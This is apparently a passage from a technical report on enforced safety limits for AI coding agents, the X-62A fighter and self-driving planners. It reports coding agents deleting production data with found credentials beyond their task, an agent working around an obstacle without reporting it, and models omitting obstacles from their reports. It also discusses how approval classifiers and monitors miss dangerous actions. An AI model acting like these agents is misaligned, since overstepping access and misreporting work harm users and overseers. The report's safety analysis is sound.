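The two explanations are compatible, since the agent's output caused the deletion and the permissions allowed it. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but few engineers would do that to make a routine change. An excessive permission can stay harmless for years if nobody uses it, and an agent that tries many commands is more likely to find it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS introduced mandatory peer review only after the incidents, which suggests Amazon thought correcting one engineer's permissions was not enough.

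### PocketOS, April 2026: a valid token

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according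 to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details from the chatbot, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match what caused its action. The volume was missing whether or not the explanation was accurate. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though The Verge reports that the data were eventually recovered.

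| Case | Limit stated in words | Fixed check | What happened at the check | Who disputes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Code freeze | None described | Nothing to reach | Replit apologised, though some details remain open |
| Kiro | None reported | Two-person sign-off | Never triggered, because the agent had an engineer's broad permissions | Amazon blames the permissions, not AI |
| PocketOS | Safety rules for the agent | Railway's check of the token | Reached and passed, because the token was valid | No denial reported, but the agent's explanation is unreliable |

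### What instructions can still do

The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping to report it. OpenAI measured a related behaviour in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

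Written instructions can change an agent's behaviour a good deal, and they are particularly useful for reporting. A program can log that a file was missing, but it can't easily make a model explain how that affected the result. Instructions can substantially reduce omissions from an agent's reports but don't eliminate them, so a user can't treat a report that mentions no obstacles as proof that there were none. Engineers can add a fixed check to guard against database deletion, and the instruction then only has to reduce how often the agent triggers that check.

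### Moving the limit outside the model

Separate test and live systems would probably have kept Replit's agent away from the real records. But PocketOS's agent started in a test system and reached live storage with a token that worked in both. Each environment therefore also needs its own credentials, and those for the live system have to be stored where the agent cannot read them.

An agent should also have its own permissions, not its user's. An engineer may need to rebuild a whole environment a few times a year, but an agent editing a cost report never does. OpenAI explains that Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and that a separate approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for permission. The sandbox applies the same limits however the model interprets its instructions.

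Requiring confirmation before an irreversible action helps only if the agent can't supply the confirmation itself. If Railway had required a second command to confirm the deletion, the agent could have sent that too. The confirmation has to come from a person or require a credential that the agent does not hold. Delaying the deletion is often better still. If a provider keeps deleted volumes for a few days, most deletions that would have been permanent can be undone, though this takes some extra storage. Backups under a separate account protect against the rest.

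### How readily people approve

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's command classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

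The testers had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting the product that did best in the comparison. People guarding their own customers' data would probably do better, but they would have to do far better for routine approval to be a dependable safeguard. The decline over a session resembles the automation complacency at Uber.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Users presumably reject many plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that they read a plan before answering. A confirmation for deleting a live database should therefore look different from routine ones, for example by making the user type the database's name.

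### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a trained model in place of the human approver. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, combines fixed rules with a learned monitor, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

1. A fixed list allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because version control lets the user undo them.
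3. A fast classifier, told to err towards blocking, checks everything else.
4. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. Fixed rules that forbid a command still apply, and they are checked before the classifier runs.

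OpenAI's equivalent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The companies' published error rates come from different tests, so they do not rank the products:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
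| Auto mode, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode, artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Human testers, 1,053 planted commands | 86% | Not given |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic auto mode figure because the actions came from real sessions, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history.

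Vague requests are the hardest cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because edits to project files never reach the classifier.

Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier is meant to block mass deletion of cloud storage and searches for usable credentials. A working classifier might well have stopped the PocketOS agent, but a miss rate of around one in ten is too high for it to be the only protection for a company's data. Trębacz and colleagues write that they do not expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees". Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sound advice only if those reviews are rare enough for users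 to do them carefully.

### The cost of asking

Strict approval gates interrupt work often. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Auto-review approved 713 of the requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer route by itself after four of the refusals, so only three reached a person. Human approval of every request would also scale badly because one engineer may now run several agents at once, and requests could arrive faster than the engineer can answer them, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

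Many users respond to the interruptions by turning off the checks that cause them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet and run any other command.

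A gate that requires approval less often may therefore protect more people than a stricter one that users turn off. Anthropic's data from real use provide some evidence for this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures depend on a model's grading, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

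A false alarm usually does little harm, because the blocked agent tries another way. But auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions, which a long unattended job could involve. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions users have granted, such as the one for Python, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such permissions will always be incomplete.

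## The X-62A fighter: a learned pilot under fixed safety limits

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test automated pilots. It carries people who can disconnect the AI, and researchers have also used it to test enforced flight limits, whereas the limits on the coding agents in the previous section were often only written instructions. The aircraft can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned policies first controlled its flight path in December 2022, as part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency.

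### Twenty-one flights

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights (close-range air combat) against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Over the 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

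Two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between different AI agents. They could disengage the AI independently of its software, but Kohler writes that they never needed to during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports more broadly that they never had to take over.

Even if none of the 21 flights needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights at 95% confidence. The software also changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the flights did not test one fixed system. DARPA (2023) quoted a team member as saying that the first flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations.

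A safety pilot cannot prevent every collision. The 1,200 mph is probably the two jets' closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If the agent had turned into the other jet at that distance, a surprised pilot would hardly have had time to respond. Protection therefore had to come earlier, from limits on where and how the agent could fly.

In their announcements, the Air Force and DARPA do not list the limits they enforced in the dogfights or say how often those limits corrected the agent. That count would show how much of the safety came from the learned policy and how much from the override. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force also kept the winner secret.

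A hazard analysis for a different test gives some idea of the precautions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft, possibly the X-62, in formation with another. The plan set a minimum and maximum altitude to rule out hitting the ground. The team would rehearse every scenario in simulation, and a safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time.

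### From sorting a list to flying an aircraft

Run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out its principle in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. The combined system works as follows:

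1. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any.
2. A checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program's answer.

The final list is always correct, however badly someone has written the fast program.

Flight commands are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether a command is right, so Sha applies a weaker test. The system accepts a command if the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable afterwards, and rejects it if that is in doubt. This test allows a learned policy to fly badly and lose dogfights, as long as recovery is always possible.

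Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose main control software is supposed to stay within the conditions that a second, simpler controller can handle. Boeing based the simpler one on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. ASTM, a standards body, has since published a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, which a later section covers.

### When the fallback has to take over

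For an aircraft descending towards flat ground, the switching condition follows from the height that a recovery uses up. Let h be the aircraft's height, v its sink rate, t the delay before the recovery takes effect and a the upward acceleration that the recovery provides. The aircraft loses v × t during the delay and another v² ÷ 2a while it stops descending. The learned policy can keep control only while:

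> h > v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Suppose the sink rate is 100 m/s, the delay 0.5 seconds and the upward acceleration 40 m/s², which is roughly what a 5 g pull-up provides after subtracting gravity:

> 100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 m

The monitor has to apply this test to the state that the proposed command would produce. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft falls another 10 metres between checks, so a command may look safe at 176 metres but leave the aircraft too low to recover by the next check.

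The required height rises steeply with speed. At 200 m/s it is 600 metres. If the aircraft is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, the recovery also requires the height lost during that second.

Real terrain and manoeuvres are too complicated for one short formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can work out all the recoverable states in advance, which saves computing power in flight but becomes impractical for complex vehicles. Or the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery from the aircraft's current state and trigger it when the simulated path gets too close to the ground. The simulated recovery has to end in a state the vehicle can hold indefinitely, such as a stop for a car or a level circle in clear air for an aeroplane.

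### An altitude error of 20 metres

Now suppose the system overestimates its height by 20 metres. It starts the recovery at an indicated 175 metres, when the aircraft is really at 155. After the half-second delay, 105 metres remain:

> impact speed = √(100² − 2 × 40 × 105) = 40 m/s, or about 90 mph

The monitor, the switch and the recovery all worked as designed, and the aircraft still crashed. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate sensing. Even with a 5-metre error, the aircraft would hit at 20 m/s, because an aircraft slowing at a steady rate loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

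A 20-metre buffer would cover this error and make the recovery start only 0.2 seconds earlier. To choose a buffer, though, engineers have to know in advance how large the error can be. A failed sensor might be wrong by hundreds of metres, and a buffer that large would trigger the override during ordinary low flying, so the system needs a separate check for failed sensors.

### A sudden switch or a continuous correction

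Because Simplex carries out either the learned command or the fallback, the descent example is prone to the rapid switching described earlier. The fallback pulls up, the sink rate falls slightly and the condition clears. The learned policy then pushes the nose down again, and this repeats several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out the machinery that moves the controls and give passengers a rough ride. Keeping the fallback in control until the aircraft is climbing would prevent the switching in this example.

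Another approach corrects the learned command only as much as necessary. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity B that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter lets B fall only at a rate proportional to its current value:

> rate of change of B ≥ −k × B

As B approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, so the aircraft can approach the limit but not cross it. Take B as the height above a fixed floor, and set k to 0.25 per second:

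| Height above the floor | Fastest permitted descent |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 m/s |
| 200 m | 50 m/s |
| 40 m | 10 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

The filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the learned policy proposed. If the policy proposes descending at 30 m/s, the filter allows it at 200 metres but reduces the speed to 10 m/s at 40 metres.

A gentle correction has to start early. In this example, the filter starts slowing the descent of an aircraft sinking at 100 m/s when it is 400 metres up, whereas a sudden switch could happen as low as 175 metres. Raising k to 0.4 would delay the start to 250 metres, but the aircraft would then need the full 40 m/s² of upward acceleration.

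Researchers disagree about whether barrier functions eliminate rapid switching. Hobbs and colleagues write that the functions' smooth output does so. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching among the method's problems, along with the computing power needed to solve an optimisation problem in flight. The paper favours Simplex where computing power and time are short, although it is itself proposing a Simplex design.

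### Testing the limits with a human pilot

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system based on barrier functions on the X-62A in September 2024. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the safety limits.

Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup command:

> u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

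The weight λ is close to zero far from a limit and rises to one at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre can still succeed. That manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft away from a floor, a ceiling and a vertical boundary at once. The researchers thus avoided cases where two limits require opposite responses. They set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and also tested a geofence (a boundary on the map) and a load limit of 4 g.

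The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence. It exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because the researchers' model simplified how the aircraft responds to its controls. The researchers discuss these overshoots but count all 14 tests as successes. Blending did not fully prevent control from shifting back and forth between the pilot and the backup, so the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger correction would have damped the motion but left the pilot with less control. The guardrails also activated relatively far from the floor.

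Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that is turning the method into products, so an independent test would be valuable. A test with a learned policy in control would also be valuable, because the policy may produce stranger commands than a test pilot following instructions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a barrier-based filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

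### Live sensors and more aircraft, 2025–2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that VISTA's flights had not involved real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the first point in April 2026, when AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Live sensing makes the altitude example more relevant, because a limit on how close two aircraft may get depends on measuring the distance between them. Infrared sensors generally measure direction better than distance, and the Air Force plans to add a radar next.

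HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel series of tests that month, came closest to putting a learned pilot under fixed limits. Engineers installed another developer's autonomous agent and tested safety protocols meant to keep such systems within limits set by the operator, according to Bennet (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*. Bennet does not list the limits or give results for them.

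In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control, and the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA does not mention whether the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance stays active while the AI is flying. This matters because adding a new control system can leave a vehicle without its built-in protection, as happened when Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

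Demand for such tests is growing. The Air Force had planned three research projects on the X-62A for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### Why "do no harm" ranked first

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground, has a much longer record than any override on the X-62A. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*), so it needs no trained network to recognise the ground, though it presumably cannot avoid anything missing from the map.

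Auto GCAS's top-ranked requirement is "do no harm", so it must not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Otherwise a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Staying inactive leaves the pilot unprotected, but the pilot is usually conscious and able to fly the aircraft.

The designers also ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots may switch off a system that gives false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensitive version prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but false alarms lead pilots to switch it off on a fifth of flights. If those flights are as dangerous as the rest, it prevents 0.98 × 0.8 = 78% of collisions overall. A less sensitive version that prevents 90% and stays on saves more pilots.

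The 1.5-second limit described earlier came from a 1995 flight study. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. In service, pilots can select a mode for very low flying that has smaller buffers and therefore gives less protection.

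In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, a sink rate of more than 270 m/s. By the formula above, recovering from that sink rate would take over a kilometre of height. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. The page gives no count of false activations, so the ratio of needless to justified recoveries in service is unknown.

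Priorities are harder to set when an aircraft faces several dangers at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. The aircraft might then cross a forbidden boundary while pulling up to avoid the ground. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Why aircraft are an easier case than city streets

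Engineers know in detail how an F-16 responds to its controls. Guardrails used a model with only eight variables, and its load errors were fractions of a g. An engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance as easily as an aircraft's pull-up, but predicting what other people on the street will do is hard.

A test range contains few objects, its terrain is fixed and already mapped, and the other aircraft in a test usually follows an agreed plan. A robotaxi at one junction may have to track dozens of people and vehicles, some hidden behind others, and its software has to identify each one before it can apply a rule about it.

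An aircraft close to the ground also has a clear safe manoeuvre, because pulling up is nearly always right. No manoeuvre on a street is as dependable. Cruise and Zoox cars braked hard and were hit from behind, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road while pulling over, and a car that stays where it is may block an ambulance. Road planners with fallbacks, covered in the next section, have to choose among these options, often in less than a second.

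## Road planners that combine rules and learning: what tests show

A road planner works out a car's path for the next few seconds from what its sensors have detected. Accident reports give only indirect evidence of what a rule layer adds to a planner, but researchers can measure it in simulation by running the same traffic scene with and without the layer.

### SafetyNet, 2021

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner, at a time when hand-written planners were standard in the industry and learned ones were experimental. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, and trained the planner, a neural network, on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

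The rule layer checks whether the car can physically follow each path the network proposes, whether the path breaks a traffic rule, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the layer generates simple alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. It applies the same checks to these and carries out the passing one closest to the network's proposal.

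| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With the rule layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

"Passive" means that the simulated car drove much more slowly than the human in the recording and fell behind. Vitelli and colleagues accept this in exchange for fewer collisions. The drop in uncomfortable braking is more surprising for an override, but the tests included limits on jerk, so the layer probably rejected many of the network's abrupt stops.

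Collisions stayed close to zero even with networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. A low collision rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence of the network's quality.

The layer missed some failures. In one, the network drove close to the centre line, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. The layer had checked each path without checking whether a good fallback would remain afterwards. Run-time assurance for aircraft includes that second check.

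The team also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. The road test was too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because at that rate a 150-mile drive has an even chance of ending without a collision.

### Mosaic: check, score, stop

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine two complete planners. PDM-Closed is hand-written and considers 15 candidate paths, at five speeds and three positions in the lane. FlowDrive* is a trained generative model with some extra processing of its output. At every time step the system works as follows:

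1. Each planner proposes a path.
2. A verifier rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps the same speed and direction.
3. An arbiter scores the remaining paths and picks the best.
4. If neither path passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². Nothing verifies this stop.

The arbiter's score is a product of factors between 0 and 1:

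> score = no collision × on the road × right direction × not standing still × quality
>
> quality = (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14

Because the factors multiply, a path that lies entirely off the road scores zero however comfortable it is. Among acceptable paths, the weights slightly favour caution. If two paths are equally comfortable, with full marks for comfort, one with a perfect time-to-collision score and 0.6 for progress gets a quality of 0.857, while a faster one with 0.7 for time to collision and a perfect progress score gets 0.85.

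The researchers tested Mosaic on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, using 1,118 scenes in which the simulated vehicles react to the car. They also used interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes with obstacles such as crashed cars or a jaywalking pedestrian. Scores on both run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Two planners with a shared verifier | 94.18 | 54.10 |
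| GIGAFLOW | Purely learned | 93.8 | Not given |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with extra processing | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | Purely learned | 85.37 | 36.96 |

GIGAFLOW learned to drive in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, without any nuPlan data. Mosaic scores only 0.38 points higher. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the arbiter's weights for time to collision and progress, Mosaic's score fell as low as 93.85, which nearly erased that lead. Extra processing raised FlowDrive's score by more than seven points, so the benefit of adding rules seems to depend on how good the learned planner already is.

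Combining the planners helped more in the unusual scenes. Mosaic scored ten points more than the better of its two planners, and over a third of that gain came from the ten scenes with crashed cars. Each planner alone scored zero in all ten, while Mosaic averaged 29.8, so it must have scored above zero in at least three. Presumably one planner moved the car to a position where the other could take over.

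### What removing each part did

| Version | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mosaic | 16 | 17 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 |
| FlowDrive* only, with the verifier | 15 | 23 |
| PDM-Closed only, with the verifier | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 |

The verifier prevented collisions, while the second planner mainly prevented other failures, such as getting stuck. The planners' original checks ran only below 5 m/s and triggered braking half as hard as Mosaic's. Mosaic changed both settings at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of checking at all speeds from that of braking harder.

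Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. In ten, no planner could have avoided the crash, because the scene began too late or the recording contained objects that did not exist. In two, the other vehicle was actually at fault. The last four came from sensor noise and from the assumption that other vehicles keep their speed. If the first 12 collisions also occurred without the verifier, the verifier reduced the rest from 28 to 4.

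The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. If those failures were independent, both planners would fail together in about three steps of the whole test:

> 166,806 × 0.0045 × 0.0037 ≈ 3

The hand-written planner and the learned planner failed together in 197 cases. A scene that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, despite their different designs. Having both still helped, because in 83% of the steps where one planner's path was rejected, the other had an acceptable one.

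In four of the 14 types of scene, including lane changes and following another car, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better planner alone. The researchers attribute this to occasional switches to the weaker planner's path.

### Fallbacks for broken plans

If Mosaic rejects both paths, it goes straight to an emergency stop. The earlier arbitration-graph design by Spieker and colleagues has two steps before that. Each driving behaviour must supply an intended path and a fail-safe path that avoids every place other vehicles could reach. If no behaviour supplies an acceptable path, the car first continues along the last accepted one, which can bridge a momentary fault. If that is no longer safe, it follows the fail-safe path, and it makes an emergency stop only as a last resort.

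The researchers tested this by deliberately breaking many of the planned paths in simulation. They report that the car received stable commands even when a path was very likely to be broken, but they give no figures. In a demonstration of the sequence using the video game Pac-Man, a bug leaves the character without a valid move, the verifier rejects a random move into a wall, and the character stays where it is until the planner recovers.

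The two designs also predict other vehicles' movements differently. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, Mosaic's verifier predicts a position 30 metres further on after two seconds. If the car can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², it could be anywhere between 22 and 38 metres further on. A worst-case check keeps that whole stretch clear, which protects against a driver who suddenly accelerates but may leave no room to change lanes in dense traffic.

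### What the simulations leave out

The nuPlan benchmark gives the planner a ready-made list of objects from the recordings, so it cannot test failures in the perception that the rules and the learned policy both rely on. Such failures occurred when Uber's software kept relabelling a pedestrian and when Cruise's lost track of one.

The collision counts cover only crashes that the benchmark attributes to the planner. A rear-end collision caused by a needless hard stop, which is how people were hurt in the Cruise and Zoox cases, would probably not count. Such collisions may also be rarer in the simulation than on the road, because the simulated vehicles behind follow a fixed formula for keeping their distance.

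The scenes are also short. The entire nuPlan test is about 4.6 hours of driving at ten time steps a second, split into clips of about 15 seconds. Each clip ends long before a stopped car could block an ambulance or try to pull over with someone underneath it.

A planner that scores high on this version of nuPlan does not necessarily drive better than a person. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores only 80.32, probably because the replayed car cannot respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.

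### Training with the override on or off

If an override is active while a policy trains by reinforcement learning, dangerous actions have no bad consequences, so the policy may come to rely on the override. If engineers add the override only afterwards, it may put the vehicle in situations that never came up in training, such as a sudden stop halfway through a lane change.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured both effects with a simulated drone. The drone flew a figure of eight and earned up to 250 points for staying on course, while an override corrected any command that would take it outside set limits. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot in 1,000 random layouts and counted how often it reached a goal without hitting an obstacle. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training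 and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies for tasks that included docking a spacecraft.

| Task and training | Result with the override | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, trained with the override | 214 points | 31 points |
| Drone, same but with a tenfold penalty for corrections | 211 points | 211 points |
| Drone, trained without the override | 200 points | 222 points |
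| Robot, trained with the override | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot, same but with a reward for safe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions, trained with the override | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, same but with a penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |

The drone trained without the override lost 22 points when the researchers added it. Part of that loss was inevitable because the ideal course went slightly beyond the override's limits. The drone trained with the override scored 214 while respecting those limits, so roughly eight points of the loss came from the limits themselves and 14 from not having trained with the override. This split is approximate, since scores varied by about 15 points between runs.

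The robot results are more worrying because a policy trained with the override did worse without it than a policy trained with no safety measures, which succeeded 51.4% of the time. Rewarding the policy for proposing safe actions removed most of its dependence on the override, and Yang and colleagues then had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without it. In the simulated layouts, however, removing the override still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

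Hamilton and colleagues found that policies did not always come to depend on the override. With the same task and settings, the result could vary with the random numbers used in training, so one successful run without the override proves little. In the three-dimensional version of the docking task, policies trained with a penalty for interventions did about equally well with or without the override.

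*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports training with the override. It proves that a perfect override, kept on during both training and use, does not reduce final performance compared with the best policy that never breaks the limits. A perfect override blocks every action that could make a later failure unavoidable and no others, so it leaves the best safe behaviour unchanged and the policy can still learn it. *FAITH* (2026) also supports this for a learned override, since performance fell when the researchers stopped training the policy through it.

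The proof and the experiments are compatible, because a policy that relies on an override is dangerous only when the override is missing or wrong, as real overrides sometimes are. Oh and colleagues could not calculate a perfect override for their own test, which had more than 40 variables, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. One version had no violations because it always checked that the simulated car could still stop. The test counted a stopped car as safe, though on a public road it may not be.

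Developers should therefore train with the override on, penalise the policy for triggering it, and test the policy with the override both on and off. Testing with it off shows how much protection would remain if the override failed.

### Block, replace or correct

An override can block dangerous actions in advance, so that the policy chooses only among safe ones. It can also replace a dangerous action with an unrelated safe one, or correct it to the nearest safe one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared these three methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone that moved in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each.

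All three methods prevented every violation, whereas policies without an override still broke the limits after training. Replacement performed best on average and intervened less often than correction. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved both methods.

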